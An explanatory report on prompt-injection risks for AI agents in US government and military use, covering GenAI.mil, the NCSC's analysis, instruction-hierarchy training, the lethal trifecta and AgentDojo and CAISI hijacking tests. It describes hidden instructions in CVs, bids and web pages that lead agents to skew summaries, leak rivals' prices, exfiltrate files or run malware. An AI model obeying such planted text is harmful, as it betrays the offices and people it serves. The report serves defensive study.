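# Prompt injection risks in government and defense deployments of AI agents

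## What government AI agents do and what prompt injection is

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, connected to tools, data and memory so that it can take actions as well as write text. Government offices and armed forces use agents to summarise files, sort incoming mail, search records and draft replies. Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its developer or user. The attacker can put it in something the agent will read, such as an email, a web page or an attached form. A chatbot that follows these instructions will write something false or misleading, while an agent may also send, delete or change things, using whatever access the office has given it.

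### How an agent works

An AI agent runs a language model in a loop. A hiring office, for example, might use an agent to sort job applications. The software around the model first assembles a single text containing the developer's standing instructions, the hiring officer's request, and a list of tools the model may call, such as tools for opening a file, searching the personnel database or sending an email. The model reads this text and produces more text. If the output is a tool call, such as a request to open the first application, the software runs the tool and adds the result to the text. The model then reads the updated text, which now includes the application, and produces its next output. The cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer or the software reaches a limit on the number of steps.

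The agent's instructions and everything it reads therefore form one stream of text, so a stranger's CV appears alongside the hiring officer's request. The surrounding software, not the model itself, accesses mailboxes and databases, using permissions the office has granted. The harm a misdirected agent can do therefore depends heavily on which tools it has and what those tools can access.

In chat use, the software only returns text. A clerk who pastes a memo into a chatbot and asks for a summary decides what to do with the result. The change from chat to agents is gradual, and NASCIO's *Beyond Generation* (2026), a guide from the association of US state chief information officers (CIOs, the officials who run a state's technology), divides it into five phases. In the first, the model drafts and summarises while people take all the actions. The second adds the agency's own reference material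 and some memory of the conversation. In the third, which NASCIO treats as the point where the software becomes an agent, it takes small actions within set limits, such as filing a help ticket, filling in a form from data it already holds, or routing a document for approval. A fourth-phase agent carries out a whole process across several systems, such as taking a citizen's application from intake to decision. A fifth-phase agent starts work before anyone asks.

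NASCIO adds that a chatbot can become an agent without any change to the tool itself, since sometimes an office simply lets it do more. This is a security concern because an administrator who switches on one extra permission can let a chatbot's errors lead to bad transactions instead of just bad summaries.

Agents also differ in where they get the text they read. Document-processing agents summarize, triage, draft and search records, using files that someone gives them or that the office already holds. Browsing agents open web pages, follow links and fill in online forms. To reach a document-processing agent, an attacker has to get a document into its files, which is easy where an office invites submissions from the public and harder where only staff can file. To reach a browsing agent, an attacker only needs to control a page the agent will visit or post a comment on one.

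Some products are hard to classify because they use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up passages in a chosen collection and adds them to the model's input before it answers. DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here*, an account of the first days of the Pentagon's AI platform in December 2025, quotes an anonymous defence official who believed that Google's product there drew by default on stored copies of web pages. This is one person's early impression, given as part of a complaint about accuracy, and Google did not answer DefenseScoop's specific questions. If the official was right, people who thought they were using a closed document tool were also feeding it text from the open web.

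### Direct and indirect prompt injection

In direct prompt injection, the attacker types instructions to the model. For example, a member of the public might try to get the hiring office's enquiry chatbot to ignore its developer's rules.

Indirect prompt injection places instructions in material that an agent reads for its user. Suppose an applicant adds a line to a CV in white text on a white background, telling any AI system that processes the file to rank this candidate first. The hiring officer can't see the line, but the agent's file tool extracts all text regardless of colour and passes it to the model along with the candidate's education and work history. If the model follows the instruction, the candidate goes to the top of the list, although nobody in the office asked for that. If the agent can also send email, a different hidden line could direct it to forward the other candidates'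 files to an outside address. Security specialists use the term exfiltration for moving data out of a system to someone not entitled to it.

The Center for Internet Security, a US non-profit, draws the same distinction in a paper for state and local governments. The paper, summarised in Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use*, attributes the weakness to language models' failure to keep instructions separate from other data. The Center also warns that if an agent saves the hostile text to its memory or a shared database, other sessions and applications may read it later. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the US standards agency NIST that tests AI models, calls indirect injection against agents "agent hijacking".

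For a tool that only staff can use, indirect injection is the bigger worry because an attacker can attempt it from outside by sending a file. Direct injection requires access to the tool, which means an insider or a stolen account. Press coverage does not always distinguish the two. TechRadar's *Pentagon launches new Gemini based AI platform* reported expert concern about prompt injection when the platform opened, but the expert it quoted, Joshua Copeland of Tulane University, was describing a compromised workstation or access card that now also gives access to a powerful AI console. An intruder with a working login does not need to hide instructions in a document, because the system already treats the intruder as its user.

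The hiring office is invented, but governments run or test similar tools. StateScoop's *As states move quickly to govern AI, dedicated oversight remains a challenge* (2026) describes one in San José, California, that checks contractors' submissions for missing information and drafts the reply emails. NASCIO reports that the Texas Department of Transportation is piloting an agent inside its complaint management system to help assign cases and balance workloads. Both tools process text from outside the government, written by contractors in San José and by the public in Texas. As StateScoop describes it, San José's tool stops at drafting the email, so an employee could notice something strange before it goes out.

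### How far US states have gone

The most widely repeated figure on government use of generative AI comes from NASCIO's *The 2025 State CIO Survey* (2025), which surveyed 51 state and territory CIOs that summer. Eighty-two per cent said employees in their own organisation used generative AI tools in their daily work, up from 53% a year earlier. Sixteen per cent said employees did not, and the rest were unsure.

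The 82% is the share of CIOs who reported daily AI use in their own technology offices, not the share of state employees, or of the CIOs' staff, who use AI every day. An office with a handful of regular users would count as a yes. NASCIO's own *Beyond Generation* misstates the figure as 82% of the employees in the CIO's organisation. The survey supports the conclusion that daily use somewhere in the state's technology office went from about half the states to most of them in a year.

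The work was mostly chat and drafting. CIOs listed summaries of legislation and contracts, translation, help-desk support, coding and the analysis of cybersecurity events. Public-facing chatbots for licences, permits and unemployment benefits were beginning to appear. Ninety per cent had pilot projects, but only 25% had set aside money for generative AI. The following spring, the *Government AI Landscape Assessment* (2026), by the public-services non-profit Code for America, similarly found that nearly every state had run a pilot, but only a small group had built AI into large workflows across several agencies.

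Agents that can act were rarer still. By March 2026, eight states had told NASCIO that they had some agentic tools in production. Other states were planning them. Alaska, for example, was considering an agent for its citizen portal that would retrieve documents, check eligibility and complete multi-step transactions for residents. Such an agent would be well past NASCIO's tipping point, with access to personal records and the ability to submit transactions.

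By the autumn, AI had become the top technology priority for state CIOs, and 78% of them had a governance framework for it, up from 65% in 2025. StateScoop reported those figures in November, along with a separate NASCIO survey of the officials who lead AI work in 33 states and territories. In that survey, 83% said their state had a process for agencies to submit proposed AI uses for review, but only just over half said they could enforce their policies, and 75% named limited staffing among their biggest challenges. Having a framework is therefore weak evidence that anyone has examined what a particular agent can read and do.

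### GenAI.mil and Agent Designer

The US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War, and here the Pentagon) opened GenAI.mil on 9 December 2025. The platform gives about three million service members, civilians and contractors access to commercial AI models on their government computers. Its first product was Google's Gemini for Government. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told everyone in the department to log in and work it into their routines immediately, and DefenseScoop found personnel doing so with little or no training. They used it for emails, memorandums, award packages, performance reviews and orders.

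The Defense Department adopted generative AI quickly. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said roughly 80,000 people in the department were using it when the second Trump administration began. *Tinker AI workshop draws overflow crowd*, from the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center, reports that GenAI.mil passed a million users in just over a month. In late June 2026, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2026) reported a total of over 1.6 million. In September, Mazol put the total at 1.7 million and said about half a million of them used generative AI "pretty much every day" (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*).

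Officials have given inconsistent user counts. Within two days of Mazol's remarks, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a much higher number from another senior official. A weekly count cannot exceed the number of people who have ever used the system, so one of the two figures was out of date or measured something else. A fair reading of the figures is somewhere between half and two thirds of the workforce.

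At first, all of this was chat. That changed on 10 March 2026, when Google announced Agent Designer for GenAI.mil (Kelly, 2026, *Gemini for Government*). Users build an agent by describing in ordinary language what it should do, without writing any code. According to the Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer*, the agents can perform multi-step tasks, take in various data sources and be shared with a user's team for immediate use. In less than five weeks, staff had built more than 103,000 of them, an official told Breaking Defense (*Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks*, 2026). By late June, the CDAO was citing hundreds of thousands.

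The agents are used less than these totals suggest. Breaking Defense also obtained usage figures of 1.1 million sessions by mid-April and about 180,000 sessions a week, where a session is one person using one agent once. That is roughly eleven sessions per agent since launch, which means many agents must have been tried only a few times. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* put the platform's users at 1.2 million at the time. Even if a different person had run every session, at most 15% of users would have used an agent in a given week.

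The word "agent" is also used loosely here. The most popular ones draft after-action reports and staff estimates (formal assessments of what an operation will require), and a person should review the draft before submitting it. The Air Force centre describes agents as narrow assistants for specific tasks. Many of these would fall in the first or second phase of NASCIO's scale. The published counts do not separate agents that only draft from agents that can send, file or change something, which is the breakdown most needed to assess prompt injection. The counts do show that many people without security training have been deciding what an agent reads and which colleagues receive the agent.

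### Grades of data and network

What an attacker could reach inside the Pentagon through a hostile document depends on where the agent runs and what information it is allowed to hold. Four terms recur in official papers on the subject.

Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is US government information that is not classified but that agencies must still protect, such as personnel records or export-controlled technical drawings. DefenseScoop reported that users could enter CUI into GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, from the start. The Pentagon added a military version of ChatGPT on 31 August 2026 and cleared it for CUI as well, according to *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (Oliverio, 2026). An agent limited to "unclassified" work can therefore hold a good deal of information that a foreign intelligence service would want.

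NIPRNet is the Pentagon's network for unclassified information, and staff use it for much of their everyday email and office work. It connects to the internet through gateways that the Pentagon controls. Messages and web pages written by strangers, including any hidden text they contain, can pass through these gateways.

The Pentagon assigns cloud services an impact level (IL) based on the sensitivity of the data they may hold. IL5 covers sensitive unclassified data, including CUI, and IL6 covers information classified as Secret. The agents on GenAI.mil have an authorization to operate at IL5, which means an authorizing official has formally accepted the security risk of running them. The official who spoke to Breaking Defense cited this as proof of "rigorous security controls", but an impact level doesn't measure how a model responds to a hostile file.

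An air gap separates a network from the internet and from less trusted networks. It stops an outsider from emailing an agent directly, but files still have to come in, usually through controlled gateways or on physical media. The Pentagon keeps Secret information on a separate network called SIPRNet and Top Secret information on another, JWICS. Mazol said in September 2026 that the department would put frontier models (the most capable commercial ones) on both networks and into special access programs, which restrict information even among people with clearances.

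## How hostile text could redirect a document or browsing agent

When a hiring agent opens a CV that contains a hidden instruction, it receives that instruction and the officer's request in one stream of text. Engineers disagree about whether a model can ever learn to tell the two apart reliably, and the answer affects how much access an agency can safely give an agent. Both sides rely mostly on threat analysis, which can identify the routes open to an attacker and what an attacker could do through them, but testing is needed to measure how often attacks succeed.

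### The NCSC's argument

In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, warned that prompt injection may never go away. The warning appeared in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, whom the agency names only as David C. He wrote it for security staff who, in his experience, think they have seen the problem before.

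They are thinking of SQL injection, an attack that exploits SQL, a language for querying databases. Suppose a benefits office's website asks for a claimant's surname and pastes the entry into a database command. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can make the database run it, and may get every claimant's record back. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which gives the database a command with a blank in it and supplies the surname separately as the value for the blank. The database never treats that value as part of the command, so at worst it searches for a claimant whose surname matches the SQL fragment.

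A language model has no such blank. It receives all of the agent's input as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. That sequence includes any labels the developer puts around the CV to mark it as data. David C concludes that engineers may never be able to rule out prompt injection the way they can rule out SQL injection.

He is right to hedge this ("a good chance", "very possible"). A model that only predicts tokens might still rarely be fooled, because it could learn to predict, nearly every time, what a sensible clerk would write after reading a CV full of orders. But his argument does mean that no one can promise, as a database engineer can, that no hostile input will get through. That risk is harder to accept for a defence ministry than for an office sorting its own newsletters, because a foreign intelligence service can keep trying and may need to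 succeed only once.

David C suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with privileges that is tricked into using them for someone who lacks them. A print service might have permission to read every file on a server and print any file a user names without checking whether that user may see it. Programmers can fix the print service by adding that check, but the same fix fails for the hiring agent. The software around the model can detect that the agent is trying to open a personnel file, but not whether the instruction came from the officer or from the CV.

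Cyber agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK describe a procurement example in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). An organisation gives an agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews its permissions only at the start. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in the workflow can then change contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look normal because they record a trusted agent using permissions it was granted.

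David C recommends treating any tool the agent can call as if the attacker had direct access to it, and setting limits in ordinary software that no wording can override. He distrusts products that block known bad phrases, since an attacker can always rephrase. If an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he writes, the job may not suit a language model.

### Training models to rank instructions

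The main response is to train a model to give some sources more weight than others. OpenAI calls this ranking an instruction hierarchy. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) puts the model provider's messages first, then the application developer's, then the user's, and finally tool outputs, which include any CV or web page the agent reads.

Under this rule, the model starts with every response it could give and goes down the ranking, using each source to narrow the choice. If $B_{i-1}$ is the set of responses that the higher sources still allow, and $C_i$ is the set that complies with source $i$, the model should answer from $B_{i-1} \cap C_i$. If that overlap is empty, it ignores source $i$ and stays with $B_{i-1}$.

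Guo and colleagues taught the rule by having a second model write low-ranked messages that conflicted with high-ranked ones. The second model tested each draft on the model in training and revised it, while a small program checked whether the answer still obeyed the higher-ranked instruction. Training raised the average robustness of GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, from 84.1% to 94.1% across 16 benchmarks. The model had resisted 44% of the injections in OpenAI's own fixed set of attacks on agents, and after training it resisted all of them.

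People who could revise their attacks did better than the fixed set of attacks. Paid red-teamers (people who attack a system with permission to find its weaknesses) still succeeded on 11.7% of the tasks they tried against the trained model, down from 36.2% against the original. They averaged about 52 attempts per task. When Guo and colleagues trained an attacking model against the finished defender, the attacker's success rate started low and kept climbing.

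So training makes attacks rarer and harder to carry out, including kinds of attack that the model hasn't seen. David C himself lists it among the partial remedies. But neither result gives an agency the equivalent of a parameterised query, and *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) provides direct evidence about why. The researchers wrapped identical passages of web text in the labels for different sources and trained simple classifiers to read, from a model's internal activity, which label was in force. When they then gave the models text whose style and label disagreed, the style outweighed the label. Writing that sounded like a user's registered mostly as a user's, even inside the label for tool output. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

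This finding is awkward for anyone relying on labels set by the developer, because the attacker still controls the style of the text. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) also describes the instruction hierarchy as brittle in recent evaluations of commercial models.

Even a model that follows the rule perfectly is left with a gap, because lower-ranked instructions are overridden only when they conflict with higher-ranked ones. For example, a bid might contain an instruction to open any summary with the firm's safety record. That doesn't conflict with "summarise this bid", so under the rule as Guo and colleagues state it, the model may comply. A developer can add an instruction to take no orders from documents, but because bids are written to persuade, somebody still has to decide which passages count as orders.

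OpenAI's security staff have run into the same difficulty. *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the most effective real attacks now resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people by plausible lies. One 2025 example read like a routine follow-up about personnel paperwork, and in testing it worked half the time with one particular user request. OpenAI says that spotting such a message is as hard as spotting a lie, often without the context needed to judge it. It recommends designing the system so that a successful manipulation does limited damage, which is close to the NCSC's position. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* quotes the company as calling firm guarantees "challenging".

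OpenAI and The Decoder differ over how worried to be. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service clerk. An employer expects customers to deceive its clerks now and then, so it caps the refunds they can give. OpenAI also makes a similar comparison with online scams, which The Decoder considers misleading. In a large ministry, it matters that a story that fools one clerk may not fool the next, whereas thousands of copies of the same agent share the same weakness.

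### The lethal trifecta and the privilege-drop rule

An administrator needs a quick way to tell which agents are dangerous when the model is fooled. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", offered one in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (June 2025). He wrote that an agent is open to data theft when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Removing any one of the three blocks this route to data theft.

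An agent can leak data through outbound channels that are less obvious than email. It can load an image from a web address that contains the stolen data, or give its user a link that sends the data when clicked. Willison notes that vendors have usually fixed such flaws by closing the outbound channel. He has little faith in filters sold as catching 95% of attacks, because 95% is a failing grade in web security.

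Government work tends to give an AI agent two of the three: access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to send data out. A document-processing agent has the office's files and reads text from outsiders, so the outbound channel is the one to remove. A browsing agent reads untrusted pages and can't open them without sending requests, so the one to remove is access to private data. An agent that sorts a public mailbox, searches case files and writes replies has all three.

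The trifecta covers only data theft, but an agent with no outbound channel can still do harm if it can approve a claim or delete a record. The "Agents Rule of Two" therefore counts the ability to change things as well as the ability to communicate. *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) discusses this rule as a successor to the trifecta.

David C passes on a stricter rule from an exchange on X between Willison and Baibhav Bista. While a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An agent reading a stranger's email could then do only what the office would let a stranger do, which is very little. A caseworker's agent reading a claimant's letter could open that claimant's file but nobody else's, and it could not approve the claim, because claimants can't approve their own claims.

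The rule is attractive because agencies already know what each class of outsider may see and do, but it makes agents less useful. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* noted that the rule's author accepted it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". The rule also becomes more restrictive when an agent reads text from several people, since the safe interpretation is that the agent keeps only the privileges all of them share. An agent reading bids from rivals in a sealed tender would keep almost none.

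### Where outsiders can write

The Center for Internet Security's *Prompt Injections* (2026) rates prompt injection as "likely an increasing threat" to US state and local governments because they have adopted generative AI widely, the technology is susceptible, and attackers intend to target it. To apply the privilege-drop rule, an agency needs to know who can put text in front of an agent, which varies a good deal across government work.

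| Entry point | Who can write there | What the writer could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Public comments on proposed rules | Anyone | A summary that inflates or buries a position |
| Records requests | Anyone | Passages the office should have withheld |
| Bids and supplier paperwork | Bidders and their subcontractors | A better score, or rivals' prices |
| Visa and benefit files | Applicants, and the lawyers, employers and doctors who supply evidence | A favourable case summary, an approval, or other people's records |
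| Inbound email | Anyone with the address | Forwarded files, or an action such as a download |
| Open-source intelligence | Anyone who publishes online | A false picture of events, or a hint of what analysts are searching for |
| Captured documents | The enemy | A misleading translation, or a low priority for an important file |
| Shared drives | Staff and contractors, plus any outsider whose file someone saved there | Whatever a colleague's agent can reach |
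| Tool descriptions | The tool's maker, or someone who has compromised it | Selection of the attacker's tool, and the data passed to it |
| Agent memory | Anyone whose text the agent once stored | Influence over later, unrelated tasks |

Public comments are the most open of these. Cary Coglianese, who studies regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, told a panel that agencies have already used AI to analyse the thousands of comments some rules attract, according to Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026). The White House's *Modernizing the Regulatory Comment Process* (2024) described a tool that reduced 300,000 comments on one proposal to 30,000 distinct ones, and a Regulations.gov check meant to ensure that submitters are human. Neither measure does much to prevent injection. A person can pass the check and then paste in hostile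 text, and a tool that removes duplicates will keep a hostile comment that is unlike the others.

Records requests pose a different problem because the requester is entitled to tell the office what to look for. An agent that helps with these requests has to act on an outsider's words while holding files it must partly withhold. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tests models with instructions hidden in source documents that they convert into compliance paperwork. One type of hidden instruction tests for this kind of leak and is meant to make the model include information it should have redacted.

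Applicants for visas, benefits or grants have a motive to manipulate the agent, though they have more to lose than an anonymous commenter because their names are on the file. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) treats the applicant's submission as a document controlled by an adversary. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in Municipal Document-Processing Copilots*, Cisneros-González, Ondiviela García and Sánchez-Soriano tested four models in the role of a town hall assistant reading citizens' papers. A paid adviser who prepared the form could also have added the hidden line without the applicant's knowledge.

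When an agent reads email, an attacker no longer needs a person to click on anything. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of a phishing message that gets a mailbox-monitoring agent to download malware. There is a precedent in a flaw called EchoLeak, in which a single inbound email made Microsoft's Copilot assistant send out files, according to course slides from UT Austin.

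Open-source intelligence is the analysis of public material such as social media posts and news sites. Dekens (2026), in *When the Source Attacks Back*, warns fellow investigators that prompt injection is coming to their field. People who expect a foreign intelligence service to watch their accounts can post text aimed at its software as well as its analysts. An enemy can also plant hostile text on a laptop or in a folder of papers and leave it to be found, which requires no network access. These files may end up on classified networks.

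The danger of a shared drive is that people lose track of where a document came from. Once a colleague saves a supplier's attachment to the team folder, it looks like an internal document, so an administrator who trusts all internal files also trusts the supplier's text. Agent memory hides the source in the same way, since a stored line can take effect weeks later, when the original document is no longer in view.

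Tool descriptions are the least visible entry point for hostile text. A model chooses among its tools by reading a short description of each, so whoever writes a description can influence the choice. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners report that models more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions, and that attackers can publish malicious tools under names close to those of real ones. They recommend keeping an approved list of tools and writing descriptions in a standard format without sales language.

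### Skewed summaries

For many government offices, a skewed summary may be a bigger problem than the stolen data and unauthorized actions that most advice on prompt injection focuses on, because it is easier for an attacker to achieve. Even an agent with no outbound connection and no power to change anything can read hostile text and write a skewed summary that someone believes.

Liav Caspi, formerly of the Israeli military's cyberwarfare unit, told Defense News, in an article that Marine Corps Times carried, that an injected assistant is "like having a spy in your ranks". He proposed limiting the assistant's access. He compared an attack on Ask Sage, a tool the US Army uses to restrict what data AI models can reach, to an insider confined to one room who can't carry anything out. This restriction deals with theft, but officers who consult the assistant will still get advice shaped by the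 attacker.

The usual safeguards also fail to prevent a skewed summary. Least privilege, which gives an agent only the access its task needs, doesn't help when the task is to read the document. Blocking outbound traffic doesn't help either. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* covers a Lockdown Mode in OpenAI's products that restricts outgoing data, but injected text can still affect the accuracy of a response in that mode. The privilege-drop rule also does little, since a bidder is allowed to describe its own bid and the skewed summary is, in effect, the bidder's description under the agency's letterhead.

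A manipulated summary is also harder to detect than a theft, which may show up in network logs, or a wrongful payment, which leaves a transaction record. A summary that omits one bad inspection result looks like an ordinary model error, and the only sure way to find the omission is to read the original, which is the work the office wanted to avoid. How much one hostile document can affect depends on how many documents the model reads together. If the software gives a model fifty public comments at a time, one of them could distort the summary of the other forty-nine.

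People already attempt prompt injection where the stakes are much lower than in defence. Nordqvist (2026), in *1% of resumes contain hidden prompts to trick AI hiring tools*, reports on a study of 200,000 CVs. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) found prompts aimed at AI reviewers in published scientific papers. In May 2026 a Brazilian labour court penalised two lawyers for white-on-white text in a petition, which Kilpatrick's *Prompt Injection Hacking* describes as the first reported judicial sanction of its kind. The hidden text called for superficial legal scrutiny, and the court's AI flagged it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection*. These cases show that people are willing to try prompt injection, but not that it works. They also include only attempts that someone noticed, so they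 probably overrepresent clumsy ones.

### A tender with hidden text

Tenders are a likely place for a skewed summary to cost public money. The Department of Commerce (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which some agencies found a 40% increase in proposals, driven by AI tools, with nearly 90% of them non-compliant, which is a strong reason to let software do the first reading. National Law Review's *Shadow AI in Government Contract Proposal Evaluations* (2026) warns contractors that evaluators may already be using generative AI to summarise proposals and assist with selection, often without the solicitation disclosing it. No US federal acquisition rule governs the practice, according to Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026).

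In a hypothetical case, a military logistics office wants to buy field generators, and four firms bid. The office's agent reads the bids, scores each on price, delivery and technical merit, ranks them and drafts a recommendation. It can also open the tender folder and email bidders clarification questions. Firm C delivered late on its last contract, and its bid contains an instruction in white text for any automated evaluator to give the firm the top technical score and leave out the late deliveries.

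Firm C uploads a PDF. The virus scanner passes it because the file contains only text and no malicious code. A scanner for hidden text could stop the attack at this point. *PhantomLint* (2025) describes one for PDFs and web pages, tested on 3,402 documents. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* proposes converting each submission to a clean standard form and flagging injection attempts to the evaluators. An office could also convert every page to an image and extract the text from it, so that the model receives only what a person would see. All of these fail if Firm C puts its request in visible text, phrased as guidance to evaluators on page 180.

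Next, the file tool extracts the text and the software adds it to the model's input. If the other three bids are in the same input, Firm C's text can also influence how the model reads them. The control is to process each bid in a separate session that has no access to the others. Training in the instruction hierarchy makes the model less likely to obey instructions in Firm C's bid, but it may still do so.

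If the agent obeys, it gives Firm C a technical mark of nine instead of six and leaves the late deliveries out of its summary. The office could require a quotation and page number for every mark, and use an ordinary program to check that each quotation exists. This would expose invented strengths but not omissions, so the delivery record should come from the government's own contract files, which Firm C can't edit.

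Ranking is the easiest step to protect, because ordinary software can apply the published weights to the marks and text hidden in a bid can't change the arithmetic. It is also the least useful step to protect alone, since the software would still count a false mark. A better check is for an evaluator to mark some bids before seeing the agent's marks, then investigate any large gap between the two. Some designs keep untrusted text separate from ordinary software throughout an agent, and researchers have begun to test them.

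The hidden text could instead contain an instruction to include the rivals' prices in a clarification email to Firm C. All three parts of the trifecta are present. An approved list of recipients would not help, because Firm C is a legitimate recipient. Separate sessions would help, because the agent would have no rival prices to send. Requiring a person to read each email before it goes out would also help.

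Finally, the contracting officer receives a two-page recommendation to choose Firm C. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners call for mandatory human approval at decision points, and the officer's signature is the last control before the award. That control is weak if the officer reads only the recommendation, which repeats Firm C's account of itself. Opening the winning bid and the runner-up gives the officer a fair chance of noticing that page 180 is strange or that the delivery history is missing. The agent should not have permission to issue the award or start a payment.

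If a losing firm protests, the stored PDF still contains the hidden text. An investigator can connect that text to the ranking if the office logged the model's full input and output, as David C suggests.

### A supplier's website

Now suppose that before signing, the officer asks a browsing agent to check Firm C's website for its safety certificate, address and past customers. The firm controls every word on the site, so it can show the agent a different page from the one a human sees, and change that page the next day. The office has the bid on file, but it has no copy of the page the agent read unless the agent saves one.

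The agent first searches for the supplier and picks a result, which might be the supplier's site, a review page where a rival has posted, or a lookalike site. Giving the agent the exact address prevents it from picking the wrong site. A list of approved sites helps less than usual, because the supplier's own site has to be on it.

Then the agent opens the page and reads it, including any hidden text. A scanner can look for invisible text here too, and instruction training again lowers the odds that the agent will follow it. Limiting the agent's information and logins beforehand is more dependable. If the agent starts in a fresh browser, logged in to nothing, with only the firm's name and three questions, an attacker can steal little from it. The Decoder lists logged-out browsing among OpenAI's recommendations to users. If an officer instead asks the tender agent to check the firm's website,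 hidden instructions there could lead it to disclose all four bids.

Suppose an officer uses an agent to check a supplier, and text on a web page directs the agent to open another link for verification, with rivals' prices written into the address. Opening the link would send those prices to the site's operator. OpenAI describes a safeguard in ChatGPT that detects when an address would carry information from the conversation to a third party, then either shows the user what would be sent or blocks it. An office could add its own rule that the agent may open addresses found on a page but may not compose new ones. The agent should also need a person's approval to submit forms or download files, since a supplier check requires neither.

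None of these network controls can prevent a false report if the page has led the agent to call an expired certificate current. The officer needs to check the agent's report against sources that Firm C didn't write: the issuing body's register for the certificate, a company registry for the address, and a phone call for past customers. A saved copy of each page, exactly as the agent received it, would let a colleague find the hidden text later.

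## What controlled tests and red-team competitions have measured

Researchers measure how often prompt injection works by giving an agent an ordinary job, planting an instruction in something it will read, and checking whether it carries the instruction out. Some write the attacks in advance and run them automatically, while others recruit red-teamers who keep changing an attack until it works.

### How AgentDojo scores an agent

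US and UK government researchers have built on AgentDojo, an automated test from the Swiss university ETH Zurich. It puts an agent in one of four simulated settings: a bank, a travel-booking system, the messaging service Slack, or an office with email, calendar and cloud files. Each setting has its own tools and lists of jobs a user might want done and goals an attacker might have. In the bank, for example, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a text file, and the attacker wants a payment to go to another account. The version in Inspect Evals, a public library of AI tests hosted by the UK government, has 96 user jobs and 35 attacker goals across the four settings.

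AgentDojo produces three scores. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share it completes when the data contains planted instructions. The targeted attack success rate is the share of test scenarios in which the agent achieves the attacker's goal. An ordinary program calculates each score by checking the simulated environment afterwards, for example to see whether a file has been deleted, because a language model acting as judge might be misled by the same injected text as the agent.

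The attack success rate should be read alongside the job completion rates with and without an attack, since an agent that refuses every job is never hijacked. On AgentDojo's public leaderboard, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from February 2025, completed 89% of jobs without an attack and 77% under attack, and the attacker succeeded in 7% of scenarios. The figures for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, were 69%, 50% and 48%. Both models completed fewer jobs under attack, so someone could use hostile text to stall casework in a benefits office without stealing anything.

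The leaderboard scores also depend on more than the model. When the Inspect Evals developers ran GPT-4o through their own version of the benchmark, the same type of attack succeeded in 31% of scenarios, compared with 48% on the leaderboard. Most of the gap is probably because their version uses different software to run the agent and a slightly different set of tasks. An agency that puts a commercial model inside its own software can expect a similar shift, up or down.

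### The US and UK tests of January 2025

The US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, thought AgentDojo's attacker goals were too mild. Its extended version, *AgentDojo-Inspect*, fixes bugs, drops weak tasks and adds attacker goals closer to what a government would fear. In one, the agent sends all of the user's cloud files to a stranger. In another, it downloads a program from an untrusted address and runs it on the user's computer, which would give the attacker a foothold for an ordinary cyberattack.

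CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes the institute's tests of agents built on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the best models at resisting AgentDojo's attacks. Red-teamers from the institute and the UK AI Security Institute wrote new attacks for this model using a random selection of the office tasks, then tried them on office tasks they had held back. The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of scenarios, and the strongest new one in 81%. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, although the team had not designed them for those.

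The model was the same in both cases, so the 11% mostly measured how well it resisted attacks already in circulation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now two years old, and neither figure describes a current product. The gap is still a good reason to ask who wrote the attacks behind any low score, and whether they wrote them for the model being tested. Inspect Evals notes that the US and UK institutes have kept their stronger attacks private, so a ministry that downloads AgentDojo and runs it on its own agent is likely to get a result that makes the agent look safer than it is.

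In a separate experiment, the institute tested five attacker goals and tried each attack 25 times. The goals ranged from sending a harmless email to a full extortion scheme, in which the agent emails out the user's five largest files, deletes the originals and sends a ransom demand. The average success rate was 57% after one attempt and 80% after 25, but rates varied widely by goal. Running a malicious script was one of the easier goals and one of the most damaging, while the extortion scheme succeeded much less often. An office that holds medical records needs the rate for mass file theft, because an average that includes harmless emails could badly mislead it.

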